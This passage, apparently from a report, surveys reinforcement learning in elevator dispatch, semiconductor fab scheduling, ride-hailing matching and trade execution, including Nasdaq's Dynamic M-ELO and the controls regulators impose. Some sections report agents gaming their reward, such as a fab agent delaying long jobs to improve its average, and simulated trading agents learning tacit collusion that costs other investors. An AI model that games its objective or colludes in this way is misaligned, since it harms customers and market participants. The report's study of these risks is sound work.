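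This separation lets engineers change the dispatcher without redesigning the safety equipment. Smans's *Enabling Innovation Through an Internet of Things (IoT) Platform* presents a platform that runs alongside the elevator's controller and leaves the safety chain unmodified. If a learned policy on such a platform sent a car to the wrong floor, the door locks would still work. Certified safety equipment has to stop a dangerous movement whatever command led to it, so nobody has to prove that a neural network will never give a bad command.

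The remaining harm is long or unequal waiting. Door locks cannot detect that a policy keeps skipping a floor, and a wheelchair user there may have no other way down. The published results would not show this either, because they average over all floors. A building that tried an RL dispatcher would need to record waits for each floor, and it could override the policy by sending the nearest car to any call that had gone unanswered for too long.

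## Where does reinforcement learning schedule factories and vehicle fleets, and who bears its mistakes?

Some factories and ride-hailing companies have let learned policies make decisions in live operations, such as which job a machine takes next or which driver collects a passenger. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the companies' own papers.

### Why a large plant cannot compute its best schedule

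In the job-shop scheduling problem, each job has to visit several machines in its own fixed order, and each machine handles one job at a time. The task is to choose the order in which every machine takes its jobs so that, for example, the last job finishes as early as possible. With ten jobs and ten machines, each machine can take its jobs in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million, which gives up to

(10!)¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁶⁵

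combinations, though many of them are impossible to carry out. The problem is NP-hard. In practice, this means that no known method solves every case exactly without the computing time exploding as the number of jobs and machines grows.

A chip plant is far larger and more complicated than this. Wafers go through hundreds of steps and return to the same machines many times, and some machines process several lots (batches of wafers that travel together) at once. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, point out that even a solver that finished within a few hours would be too slow. Machines break down and processing times vary, so a plan is out of date within minutes. Plants therefore use dispatching rules, which choose among the waiting lots whenever a machine becomes free. A rule may take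 the lot that arrived first or the one with the earliest due date.

Research on RL for such problems started with Wei Zhang and Thomas Dietterich in 1995. They used it to schedule NASA's installation and testing of space shuttle cargo before each flight. Their program began with a schedule that ignored limits on staff and equipment, then repaired it by moving tasks or assigning them to other resources. It learned through RL to predict which partly repaired schedules would lead to short, workable ones. In their tests, it found better schedules than an established repair method for the same task.

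### Adjusting the rule instead of replacing it

Zhang and Dietterich's program worked out a whole schedule in advance, but a chip plant needs a decision every time a tool falls idle. *Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chipmaker Micron handles this. The scheduler rates each lot waiting for the tool on several factors, multiplies each rating by a weight and starts the lot with the highest total. Engineers used to set the weights by hand, but RL agents now set them for each tool according to the work in progress there.

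Suppose each lot has two ratings from 0 to 1, one for urgency and one for how well it fits the tool's current setup. Lot A rates 0.9 for urgency and 0.2 for fit, while lot B rates 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on urgency and 0.3 on fit, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.55, so A goes first. If the agent changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.70. The tool then takes B first, which avoids a changeover but makes A wait longer.

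The agent is easier to supervise because it sets weights instead of choosing lots itself. A policy that picked lots directly could make thousands of choices in a shift, too many for anyone to check. A set of weights is short, and the engineers already know what each one means. They can compare it with last week's settings and, if they dislike the results, restore the old weights to get the old behaviour back.

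The rest of the rule also stays in force when an agent adjusts only one number in it. In *Yield Improvement Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dispatch Rule Tuning*, Norman, Dawadi and Yedidsion (2024) let an agent set one number, T, in a rule for ten simulated machines, some of which produced slightly more good chips than others. The rule kept a lot off a lower-yield machine if the lot was due in more than T hours, so a smaller T made more lots wait for a better machine. Factory staff might reset such a number once a week, whereas the agent reset it every simulated half hour. A bad value of T could make lots late or leave machines idle, but it could not trigger a changeover lasting several hours for a single lot, because a separate part of the rule forbade that.

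The agent is limited to schedules that some setting of the rule would produce, so a policy that chooses lots directly might find better ones.

### Two plants that use it

Micron trained its agents on nearly two months of real scheduling data, keeping the last two weeks for evaluation. The agents then ran in shadow mode, suggesting changes and forecasting the results. Engineers then decided at each shift whether to follow the suggestions, and eventually the agents ran autonomously. The agent that Sood and colleagues describe was meant to get more wafers through the bottleneck tools. It was rewarded for efficiency at those tools, provided that lots did not exceed their waiting-time limits more often.

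The paper charts the percentage improvement in each shift. Shifts with no improvement or a negative effect, in which the system went back to the engineers' default settings, appear as zero, so the chart cannot show a loss. If the agent gained 4% in one shift and would have lost 2% in the next, the chart would show 4 and 0, an average of 2% instead of 1%. The comparison also depends on an estimate of what the default weights would have achieved, since a plant can't run the same shift twice. Employees of Micron, which uses the system, and minds.ai, which developed it with Micron, wrote the paper. They conclude that the system has "virtually no downsides", but the chart is weak support for that because it counts losses as zero.

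The other deployment is in display manufacturing. *Practical Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Photolithography Scheduler in Mass Production* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduler for photolithography, the step that prints circuit patterns and a bottleneck in making the displays. The agent used a neural network to estimate Q-values and trained in a simulator based on past production data. Kim and colleagues report that over a year of actual production, it met its targets for each step more closely than the existing rule-based scheduler, spent less time on setups and was better at assigning lots. This is a stronger test than a few weeks would be, because a year is long enough to include many changes in products and equipment.

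Action filters removed unacceptable choices before the agent could make them, and other schedulers ran in parallel and competed with it. These safeguards may account for some of the results. This report also comes from insiders, at least in part, since *On Scheduling a Photolithograhy Toolset Based on a Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) lists Eungjin Kim, the first author of the later paper, as an employee of Samsung Display.

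Both deployments go further than any factory study in Mayerhoff and Schmidt's review.

### Do simulated gains carry over?

Stöckermann and colleagues ran the same learning methods on three simulated plants. Minifab, a public test model, has five machines. SMT2020, also public, has more than a thousand machines and ten products. The third plant uses real industry data. It has about as many machines as SMT2020 but more than ten times as many products, and it includes many steps that only certain machines can perform.

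The better method, an evolution strategy, tries many variations of a policy and moves towards the ones that score best. On the public models, it reduced tardiness, the total time by which lots miss their due dates, by double-digit percentages. On the industry data, it reduced tardiness by at most 4% and raised throughput by at most 1%. A more standard RL method improved only the five-machine plant. The real plant was harder to improve partly because its experts had already tuned a separate combination of rules for each group of machines. A 1% gain could still be worth a lot in a plant that costs millions of dollars a week to run. However, when the researchers tested the policy on different mixes of work, on each measure it did slightly worse than the existing rules for at least one mix.

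A newer study, *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger gains from agents trained in a detailed simulator based on an STMicroelectronics plant. On ten test scenarios, the best agent raised throughput by 20.7% compared with taking lots in order of arrival. Always taking the lot with the shortest processing time raised it by 13.9%, so the agent's advantage over that simple rule was about 6%. Yeganeh and colleagues did not compare their agents with rules tuned by the plant's own experts, and Stöckermann and colleagues had found little improvement over such rules. The study also used only about a month of production data and left due dates out of the reward.

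The size of a simulated gain therefore depends heavily on the rule it is compared with, and neither study tested its policy in a plant. Ride-hailing offers more direct evidence, because one company published both simulated and live results for the same cities.

### Matching drivers and riders

Every few seconds, the American company Lyft gathers the unmatched ride requests and the available drivers and looks for the best set of pairs. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, show why it does not just send each rider the nearest driver. In their example, driver B is two minutes from the first rider and driver A is three minutes away. A second rider then appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. Sending B, the nearer driver, to the first rider makes the pickups take 12 minutes in total, while the opposite pairing takes 8.

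Solving for a whole batch of requests avoids this mistake, but it ignores where each driver will end up. Lyft uses RL to estimate that part. It gives each possible match the weight

Δ = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare, p is the chance of a cancellation and d is the length of the trip. V(s) is what an average driver can expect to earn over the coming hours from the current place and time, and V(s′) is the same for the destination.

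Suppose a driver is in a suburb where V is $60. One trip pays $20 and ends where V is $50. Another pays $15 and ends downtown, where V is $70. Leaving out cancellations and discounting, the first trip is worth 20 + 50 − 60 = $10 and the second is worth 15 + 70 − 60 = $25, so the cheaper trip gets the higher weight. After the match, the software corrects V for the suburb much as Q-learning corrects a Q-value. With a learning rate of 0.1, V rises from $60 to $62.50. Lyft makes these updates continuously. In Miami, the estimates rose on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and fell back within days.

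The Chinese company DiDi uses a similar method, which Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues describe in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the learned part is limited. RL estimates what a driver's position is worth, and a conventional optimiser chooses the matches. Micron's system has a similar division, in which the agent sets weights and a fixed rule picks the lots.

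### Testing a policy on a whole city

The usual way to test a change, giving it to a random half of users, doesn't work for matching riders with drivers, because both halves share the same drivers. If the new policy spreads drivers more evenly around the city, riders in the other half also get faster pickups, so the comparison understates the benefit.

A switchback test gives everyone in a city the same policy and alternates the old and new ones by time period. In a simplified version of Lyft's design, a random draw decides which policy runs from midnight to one on Monday, and the other policy runs for the next hour. The order reverses the following week, so each policy runs during the same hours of the week. Lyft discards data from just before and after each switch. Its engineers found that most measures took two or three hours to settle, because drivers can only move to a better area when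 a passenger wants to go there. So they needed periods of more than four hours, which meant fewer comparisons each week and a longer experiment.

In Lyft's tests, the share of ride requests it couldn't match with a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and it adopted the method in all its markets in 2021.

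DiDi switched policies every three hours for two weeks in five cities. The table shows the changes under RL. The simulated figures cover only the two cities that Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues tested both in simulation and in live operation.

| City | Driver income, simulated | Driver income, live | Completed share of requests, simulated | Completed share of requests, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
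| I (large) | +4.28% | +1.98% | +3.57% | +0.26% |
| II (large) | +1.36% | +1.26% | +1.64% | +0.68% |
| IV (medium) | – | +0.28% | – | +0.45% |
| V (small) | – | −0.74% | – | −0.82% |
| VI (small) | – | +0.15% | – | −1.10% |

Driver income rose by an average of 1.34%, weighted by the number of ride requests. In City I, income rose less than half as much in the live test as in simulation, and the gain in completed trips almost disappeared. Part of the gap may be because the live version lacked some features and replaced an algorithm that DiDi had already tuned to its business. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that small cities gained little because drivers and requests there are so sparse that a short-sighted method already works well.

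The live figures may also be too low. If DiDi's markets settle as slowly as Lyft's, they spent much of each three-hour period adjusting to the switch. After DiDi adopted the policy throughout one city in late December 2021, a measure combining driver income, completed trips and accepted requests rose about 5.3% above an estimate built from 36 other cities. DiDi did not disclose the weights. This is weaker evidence than the switchback test, partly because the deployment was recent and overlapped with the holidays.

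Switchback tests also miss slow effects. A driver who earns less under the new policy and quits two months later would have worked under both policies during the test, so the departure would not show up in the comparison.

### When a lot waits too long

In chip plants, some steps have to follow each other within a set time. If a lot waits longer, the plant may have to rework or scrap it, or will get fewer good chips from it. Yedidsion, Dawadi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Deep Reinforcement Learning for Queue-Time Management in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, trained an agent to decide when to let lots into these time-limited sequences. In a simulator built on data from a real plant, releasing every lot as soon as possible broke 8.47% of the limits. A simple rule that kept the queue at a fixed size broke 1.19%, and the agent broke 0.96%. Over the 30 simulated days, the agent broke about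 39 limits and the rule about 49, but the agent finished about one lot fewer per day.

These results suggest that a well-trained agent need not spoil more wafers than a good rule, but they come from a simulator. Sood and colleagues say that Micron's agent was supposed to avoid extra breaches, but they give no count. Both systems discouraged breaches through the reward, so the agent could still accept some in exchange for output. Yeganeh and colleagues were stricter about corrosion, which can also ruin wafers, and filtered out any choice that broke the plant's corrosion rules.

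An agent can also cause harm by meeting its target. Stöckermann (2023), in *Dispatching in Real Front-End Fabs with Industrial Grade Discrete-Event Simulations*, first rewarded an agent only for lowering the flow factor, the ratio of a lot's total time in the plant to its pure processing time. This sometimes made deliveries later overall. One possible reason is that a day's delay adds 1 to the ratio for a lot with one day of processing but only 0.1 for a lot with ten, so an agent can improve the average by making long jobs wait. The customers for those long jobs would bear the delay. After Stöckermann added a penalty for lateness, lateness fell in all four scenarios tested.

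### What drivers and riders may lose

Total driver income can rise while some drivers lose money. DiDi's overall gain in driver income under RL was 1.34%, but drivers in City V earned 0.74% less as a group. The same can happen within a city: if 60 drivers each earn $5 more in a day and 40 each earn $2.50 less, the total still rises by $200. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues report income only as totals for each city. Azagirre and colleagues write that the change benefited drivers, but none of their four headline results measures driver pay.

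The reward also leaves out some of a driver's costs. Lyft's formula counts fares but not fuel. DiDi's method can subtract a penalty for the distance to the pickup, which the driver covers without a passenger. In simulation, its researchers tuned the penalty's weight to between 0.22 and 0.55 in City II but only 0.002 to 0.004 in City I, on a scale where fare and future value have a combined weight of 1. With those settings, a long drive to a passenger in City I would hardly count against a match, except by making a cancellation more likely.

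Companies can change whose interests come first by changing the reward. For quiet periods, *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching in Ride-Hailing* (2024) based the reward on short pickup distances, which favours passengers. For busy periods, it used the total price of the trips served, which favours drivers' income.

A newer DiDi system makes such choices explicit. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes software that briefly holds back unpromising driver-passenger pairs in case a better match appears. It uses a contextual bandit, a simpler relative of RL that learns from the result of each choice without planning a sequence of them. The reward falls more when a passenger cancels than when a driver does. The software is also limited in how often it can delay a match that would have led to a completed trip. The paper reports that in randomised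 live tests in Brazil, trip completions and driver income rose and passengers cancelled less. It also reports that DiDi now uses the system across the country.

Riders could also lose out. Lyft's formula gives a low weight to trips to areas where drivers earn little, so when drivers are scarce, people going there may wait longer or get no car. Lyft's 13% improvement is an average, so it would not show whether service had become worse in a particular neighbourhood.

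### Could the engineers take over again?

Sood and colleagues write that Micron's system improved its engineers' quality of life, because they can now set overall goals instead of adjusting individual tools. They give no measurement of this improvement. Norman and colleagues consider it an advantage that such a system can set its parameters when no human expert is available.

But an engineer who has not set the weights for a year may be slow to set them well when the agent fails. The default settings also become outdated as products and machines change. Micron's agents retrain automatically, which adds no work for the engineers but also gives them no practice. None of the factory papers tests how well engineers take over after an agent has run on its own for a long time, so loss of skill at these plants is a plausible but unmeasured risk.

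A plant could reduce that risk by running some shifts on weights its engineers have just chosen. This would keep the engineers in practice and provide a switchback test of the agent that counts losses as well as gains. The test could measure a bottleneck tool's output within a shift or two. It would be much less useful for measuring late deliveries, because a wafer spends weeks in the plant and would pass through many shifts under both policies.

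## Which trading tasks has reinforcement learning been given, and how is it confined?

Trading software can do three jobs. It can decide what to buy or sell, which is a bet on future prices. It can execute an order that a fund or person has already chosen to place, buying the shares piece by piece at the best price it can get. Or it can set the terms on which other people trade, such as an exchange's rules or a dealer's quotes. The publicly documented uses of RL are mostly in execution, but the best-documented one sets an exchange rule.

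There is much less evidence that RL picks investments. In 2022 the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, studied firms that trade at high speed with their own money. Its *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* reports that at four major firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for liquid instruments such as futures and shares relied on machine learning. But those models predicted prices, which is a supervised learning task. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* found no RL in the sample, although some firms said they might use it in the near future. According to the AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), such traders now also use AI to optimise their strategies, which may or may not involve RL.

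One likely reason for the pattern is how long it takes to find out whether a policy works. Suppose a stock-picking policy beats the market by 5% a year on average, with random swings of 15% a year. It takes about (2 × 15 / 5)² = 36 years for the average gain to reach twice its standard error. An execution policy that saves one basis point (a hundredth of a percent) per order, with swings of 30 basis points between orders, reaches the same threshold after (2 × 30 / 1)² = 3,600 orders, which a large broker may handle in weeks.

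### Buying 10,000 shares

A fund decides to buy 10,000 shares when the price is $50.00, and its broker pays $50.03 on average. The extra $0.03 per share adds up to $300, which is 0.06%, or 6 basis points, of the $500,000 purchase. Traders call this cost the implementation shortfall. Some of it may be bad luck, because the price might have risen anyway, but the order itself also adds to it by using up the cheapest offers and alerting other traders that someone is buying.

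The broker's software works with an order book, the exchange's list of waiting offers to buy and sell. A market order trades immediately at the best prices on the list. A limit order sets a price and joins the list, where it may wait a long time or never trade.

*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) treats selling a block of shares as an RL problem. The state includes the shares left, the time left, the best prices, the number of shares waiting at nearby prices and the recent flow of orders. It also includes the agent's place in the queue, since the exchange fills the earliest order at each price first. The action divides the remaining shares between a market order, limit orders at several prices and a portion held back. In one illustration, the agent has five lots on offer, withdraws two and sells them immediately to the best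 bidder. The reward compares the money from each step with what the same shares would have fetched at the opening bid. When time runs out, the agent must sell any remaining shares with a market order, so it can't avoid a loss by refusing to trade.

The difficult choice is whether to buy now or wait. Suppose an agent still has to buy 2,000 shares, and sellers are offering 1,000 at $50.02 and 1,000 at $50.04. A market order would pay $50.03 on average. A limit order at $50.00 would save 3 cents a share if it traded. If it didn't, and the price rose to $50.08, the agent would pay 5 cents a share more. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of trading is above 62.5%, because 0.625 × 3 = 0.375 × 5. The agent isn't given that chance, so it has to learn from many attempts how the result depends on the queue, the time left and the state of the order book.

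Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden system has used RL for clients' share orders since October 2020. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes the task as executing a customer's order within a set time while losing as little as possible against a benchmark. The first version's benchmark was the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the market. The TRADE's *RBC Capital Markets launches second algorithm on AI-based electronic trading platform* covers a later version, Aiden Arrival. An arrival benchmark is the price when the order comes in, much like the $50.00 above. The bank has also planned to use the technology for currencies and interest-rate products, according to *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*.

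### JPMorgan's two systems

JPMorgan started earlier, with a share-trading system called LOXM. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017) reports that the bank planned a worldwide rollout after a successful test in Europe. The bank restricted how LOXM could trade while learning and kept it within the risk controls for its electronic trading.

Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM and why we shouldn’t be using single stock algos* (2018) covers a talk by Vaslav Glukhov, who led the bank's research on electronic trading for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. LOXM chose how many shares to put in a limit order, at what price and for how long. It trained on simulated orders whose effect on the market was also simulated. Glukhov stressed that the job was narrow, and that the team had designed LOXM for particular order sizes, shares and market conditions. Informa Connect calls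 the system very successful but gives no figures.

In 2019 the bank launched a more ambitious model for currencies, Deep Neural Network for Algo Execution (DNA). The TRADE's *JP Morgan doubles down on machine learning for FX algorithms* explains that clients had to choose among a growing number of execution algorithms. DNA used simulated data to select a way of placing orders, and RL to assess the individual placements. The developers started with the G7 currencies, which trade most heavily and so provide the most data. At launch DNA only enhanced some existing algorithms, but the bank eventually wanted one algorithm for everything.

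JPMorgan later withdrew DNA. FX Markets' *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank cited problems with data interpretation and complexity, and turned to simpler models that are easier to explain to clients. These reasons don't suggest that DNA got bad prices, so good prices may not be enough to keep a model in use.

A client who has paid 6 basis points may ask why the software waited ten minutes before buying the last 4,000 shares. A broker using a conventional algorithm can answer that it buys in proportion to trading volume and that volume was low, but a broker using a neural network may know only that waiting had the highest estimated value. Glukhov said in 2018 that the bank could not just tell clients and regulators "that's what the machine tells us". An opaque policy therefore has to outperform a simple one by enough to make up for being harder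 to explain.

### The timer on Nasdaq

Nasdaq's Dynamic M-ELO uses RL to set a waiting time, and the agent never places orders itself. A Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, is a hidden order that is priced halfway between the best bid and the best offer and must wait before it can trade. The wait protects long-term investors from trading just before the price moves against them. Nasdaq set it at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020, after a study of past trades suggested that the shorter wait would protect investors almost as well.

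Making an order wait even 10 milliseconds before it can trade can be too long, because brokers' software keeps moving orders between markets and may withdraw one just before a match arrives. Nasdaq therefore trained an agent to choose the wait for each stock. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the change in September 2023, its first approval of an AI-based order type. The limits below come from the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023).

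| Part of the system | Limit |
|---|---|
| Normal waiting time | 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds, starting each day at 1.25 |
| Timing of decisions | Every 30 seconds, separately for each stock |
| Size of each change | 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds up or down, or no change |
| Unusually unstable prices | 12 milliseconds, for at least 750 milliseconds |
| No signal from the model | 12 milliseconds until a later decision restores the signal |
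| After a trading halt | 12 milliseconds until the next decision |

The learned policy takes five decisions, spanning at least two minutes, to go from the shortest normal wait to the longest. Prices can jump much faster than that, so a fixed rule outside the policy handles sudden moves. Whenever the best bid or offer changes, the system measures the midpoint's range over the past three seconds. If that range is 5 cents and the stock's threshold is 3 cents, for example, the wait goes to 12 milliseconds. Nasdaq sets the threshold from the previous day's trading, so that about 1% of that day would have counted as unstable.

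*Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes* (Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues, 2022), the research exhibit that Nasdaq filed with its proposal, describes the learned part, a neural network with 142 inputs and more than 35,000 adjustable parameters. It learns by a variant of Q-learning called a double deep Q-network. A second copy of the network changes more slowly than the first, which keeps the training from adapting too closely to the latest batch of experience. More variable prices and a wider gap between bid and offer tend to lengthen the wait, while larger trades tend to shorten it. For 90 of the 142 inputs, the researchers found no such direct relationship.

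In simplified notation, the reward is meant to be

R = λ(M₁₀ − M) + (1 − λ)(F − F₁₀)

F is the fill rate, the fraction of incoming shares that trade. M is the markout, how far the midpoint moves in either direction during the second after a trade. A move from $50.00 to $50.01 is a markout of 2 basis points. F₁₀ and M₁₀ are the values of F and M with a fixed 10-millisecond wait, and λ is the weight given to protection relative to fills.

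The agent trained in a simulator built from orders in the first quarter of 2022. The simulator used 380 of the 6,257 stocks and funds that traded this way, and those 380 accounted for 67% of the volume. A shorter wait changes when people cancel, so the simulator drew new cancellations from each user's past habits. It did not model traders adopting new strategies after the rule changed.

In simulation, the fill rate rose by 20.3% and markouts fell by 11.4% on average. Nasdaq added the two figures and advertised a 31.7% improvement, but the sum has no clear meaning because the percentages measure different things. The median stock improved less, with the fill rate rising by 11.8% and markouts falling by 3.8%. For a quarter of stocks, markouts got worse by at least 1.1%.

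Much of the gain in fills seems to have come from shorter waits rather than from the agent's skill in choosing them. A constant wait of 0.25 milliseconds filled more orders than the agent, and switching at random among the allowed waits raised fills by roughly 22%. The agent's clearer advantage over the constant wait was in markouts.

### What critics objected to

Two commenters challenged the proposal, complaining at first that Nasdaq had disclosed only some of the 142 inputs. Nasdaq then published the full list, which one commenter called vague and confusing. Nasdaq later added fuller explanations, and the SEC judged the final disclosure sufficient.

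The exhibit partly supports the complaint about clarity. Kafkes and colleagues write the markout part of the reward as M − M₁₀, which would reward larger price moves under their own definition. This is probably a slip or an unexplained sign convention, since they clearly intend to reward smaller moves. They also cite high RMSE values as proof that the simulator matches history, although a high RMSE normally means a large error.

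In the main legal objection, the commenter argued that the same order in the same market could get a different wait after retraining, as if Nasdaq were using its own judgement. A broker may use judgement, but an exchange has to match orders by established, non-discretionary methods. The SEC answered that Nasdaq fixes the procedure before each trading day and that the software can't depart from it. The SEC conceded that the model's full details are "not readily intelligible" and that nobody could predict the waits precisely. Its approval relied heavily on the fixed limits, which hold whatever the model has learned.

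The commenter also questioned Nasdaq's test for bias, which covered only the firms behind 95% of the activity. Nasdaq then checked the remaining firms and reported that in simulation each would have had the same fill rate or a better one. SEC staff accepted that gaming the timer would probably cost more than it earned, because someone would have to influence so many inputs. These orders made up only about 0.12% of the value traded in US shares.

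Nasdaq retrains the model every week, outside market hours, and deploys the new version only if it does better than the old one. Nasdaq must keep every version for the SEC to inspect, and must warn traders if it expects fills or markouts to change by 10% or more. It needs the SEC's approval to change the inputs, the range or the 30-second interval, but not to change how the model weighs its inputs.

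### Did it work in live trading?

Nasdaq finished the rollout in the second quarter of 2024 and sells the order type as a premium product. In July 2024 its chief executive, Adena Friedman, said that volumes and fill rates had each risen 20% (Basar, 2024, *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*). Basar does not give the baseline for either figure.

Nasdaq's monthly statistics were less encouraging. Between March 2024, the last full month of the fixed timer, and May, fill rates fell in all seven size categories. They fell from 86% to 80% for orders of up to 100 shares, and from 41.3% to 36.5% for orders of 1,001 to 2,000 shares. Markouts got worse in six of eight categories and improved only for the smallest trades. Market volatility is an unlikely explanation, because a standard index of expected volatility covered almost the same range in both months.

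Friedman's figure and the monthly tables could both be correct. Small orders fill far more often than large ones, so if traders send a larger share of small orders, the overall fill rate can rise even while the rate in every category falls. The two sources may also cover different periods. A comparison of two months is weak evidence, and the model is retrained weekly, so today's version may behave quite differently. A switchback test like Lyft's, alternating the old and new timers by day, would give better evidence, but Nasdaq would need the SEC's permission to bring back the 10-millisecond wait.

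Nasdaq also told traders that some stocks might go back to 10 milliseconds in the second half of May if they were newly listed or going through a corporate action, such as a share split. The rule the SEC approved does not include that value.

### Why good results on past data disappear

A backtest can mislead even if its code has no mistakes.

One cause is overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns in past data for lasting ones. If a researcher tests 100 independent, worthless strategies and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. RL makes this worse because training searches a huge number of policies for whichever scores best on the data. The quantitative investor Marcos López de Prado warned in FIA's *Exploring data with AI* (2018) that most researchers fit their models to a history that will not happen again.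 Keeping some data back for a final test helps only until the researcher uses that data to choose among versions.

The agent's trades also change the prices it learns from. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares at each cent from $50.01 to $50.05. An agent that buys 5,000 shares uses up all of those offers and pays $50.03 on average. A careful backtest can include this direct effect because the offers are in the record. But it replays the other traders' orders as if the agent had never traded, so it can't include their reaction when they notice the buying and raise their prices. According to Cheridito and Weiss, many RL studies therefore model only the direct effect or ignore both effects.

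Their remedy is a simulated market in which artificial traders react to the agent. Some trade at random, some respond to an imbalance between buyers and sellers, and one is completing a large order. The researchers' agent beat standard execution methods in this simulation, including one that sells equal amounts at regular intervals. But the researchers chose how the artificial traders behave, and real traders may react differently.

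Finally, market conditions change. A policy that learned in calm markets may be useless in volatile ones, and competitors may copy a profitable method or learn to trade against it. The strategies in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* often lost their advantage even in paper trading, where no order reaches the market, so the agent's effect on prices can't explain the loss. Overfitting and changed conditions are more likely causes. Dynamic M-ELO may be another example. Kafkes and colleagues expected distribution shift and introduced retraining to deal with it, but fill rates in May 2024, when the rollout finished, were lower than under the old timer.

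### Limits and kill switches

Rules on automated trading apply whether or not the software learns. In the European Union, the main rules for trading firms are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6. Firms must test an algorithm away from the live market, then release it with preset limits, such as on the number of instruments it trades and the size of its orders. Controls must block orders that are too large or too far from the current price, and cap the number of messages the software sends. Staff must monitor trading in real time, and the firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

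Article 9 of RTS 6 requires firms to assess their algorithms and controls every year, and the AFM has announced that it will request the reports from a number of firms and banks. The AFM expects senior managers to sign the reports and firms to understand the specific risks of machine learning.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers that have access to an exchange, or give it to clients, to run automatic checks. These must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or have an apparently mistaken price or size. The broker must control the checks itself, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year. Unlike RTS 6, the rule does not mention a kill switch by name, though many brokers have one. A separate set of rules, Regulation SCI, covers exchanges, and Nasdaq acknowledged that it applies to Dynamic M-ELO and its retraining.

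These controls suit RL because they work even if nobody understands the policy. If the limit is 5,000 shares, they block an order for 50,000 regardless of how the network produced it. They are weaker against a series of permitted orders that together mislead other traders, and AFM's *AI in Capital Markets*, a factsheet from April 2026, warns that self-learning models can find such loopholes.

A kill switch also leaves the order unfinished. If the broker stops the agent after it has bought 6,000 of the 10,000 shares, the client still needs the other 4,000, and the price may be rising. The broker needs a fallback that can take over partway through, such as a simple algorithm that buys equal amounts at regular intervals, or a trader who knows what the agent has already done.

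## Can trading agents learn to collude or manipulate prices without being told to?

In simulated markets, agents that exchange no messages and are rewarded only for their own profit have learned to collude, trading in ways that raise profits for all of them. Nobody has publicly documented this in a real market. Order limits and kill switches offer little protection against it, because they check one firm's orders at a time and each order can be ordinary.

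### A simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market where a new asset is traded each period and expires at the end of it, like an option on its last day. Speculators know what the asset will be worth when it expires and try to profit from that knowledge. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Information-insensitive investors ignore the news and buy more when the price falls below its long-run average, as a pension fund might when a hedge becomes cheap. A market maker sets the price and takes the other side of the remaining orders, weighing the cost of holding a large position against the cost of a wrong price.

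The speculators were Q-learning agents. Each chose among 15 order sizes based only on the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. None had access to the other agents' orders.

To judge whether the agents colluded, Dou and colleagues calculated what they would earn under competition and in a cartel. Suppose there are two agents, the asset is worth $12 more than usual, and every unit they buy raises the price by $1. Leaving out noise, the profits are:

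| Orders | Price rise | Agent A's profit | Agent B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4 units | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| Both buy 3 units | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| A buys 4, B buys 3 | $7 | $20 | $15 |

Buying 4 each is the competitive outcome, or Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent can earn more by changing only its own order. In a cartel, they would buy 3 each, which gives the highest joint profit. But either agent could then earn an extra $2 by going back to 4 while the other stayed at 3, and this temptation normally breaks up a cartel.

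The measure of collusion is how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the cartel level:

Δ = (π − πₙ) / (πₘ − πₙ)

Here π is the agents' actual profit, πₙ the competitive profit and πₘ the cartel profit. In the example, a profit of $17.50 gives Δ = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. In the main experiment with little noise, two agents reached a Δ of about 0.75, which meant profits about 10% above the competitive level.

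Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session ended only when no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods. That took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, depending on the settings. Dou and colleagues also tried up to nine agents. Collusion weakened as the number of agents grew, though in the low-noise market it began to weaken only with four agents.

In the low-noise market, each agent earned about 54 on average, in the model's units, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. Most of that loss would have happened without collusion. If collusion raised profits by 10%, competing agents would have taken about 98, so collusion added about 10 to the loss. Collusion also made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, which affects everyone who trades there.

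### How a price can enforce a cartel

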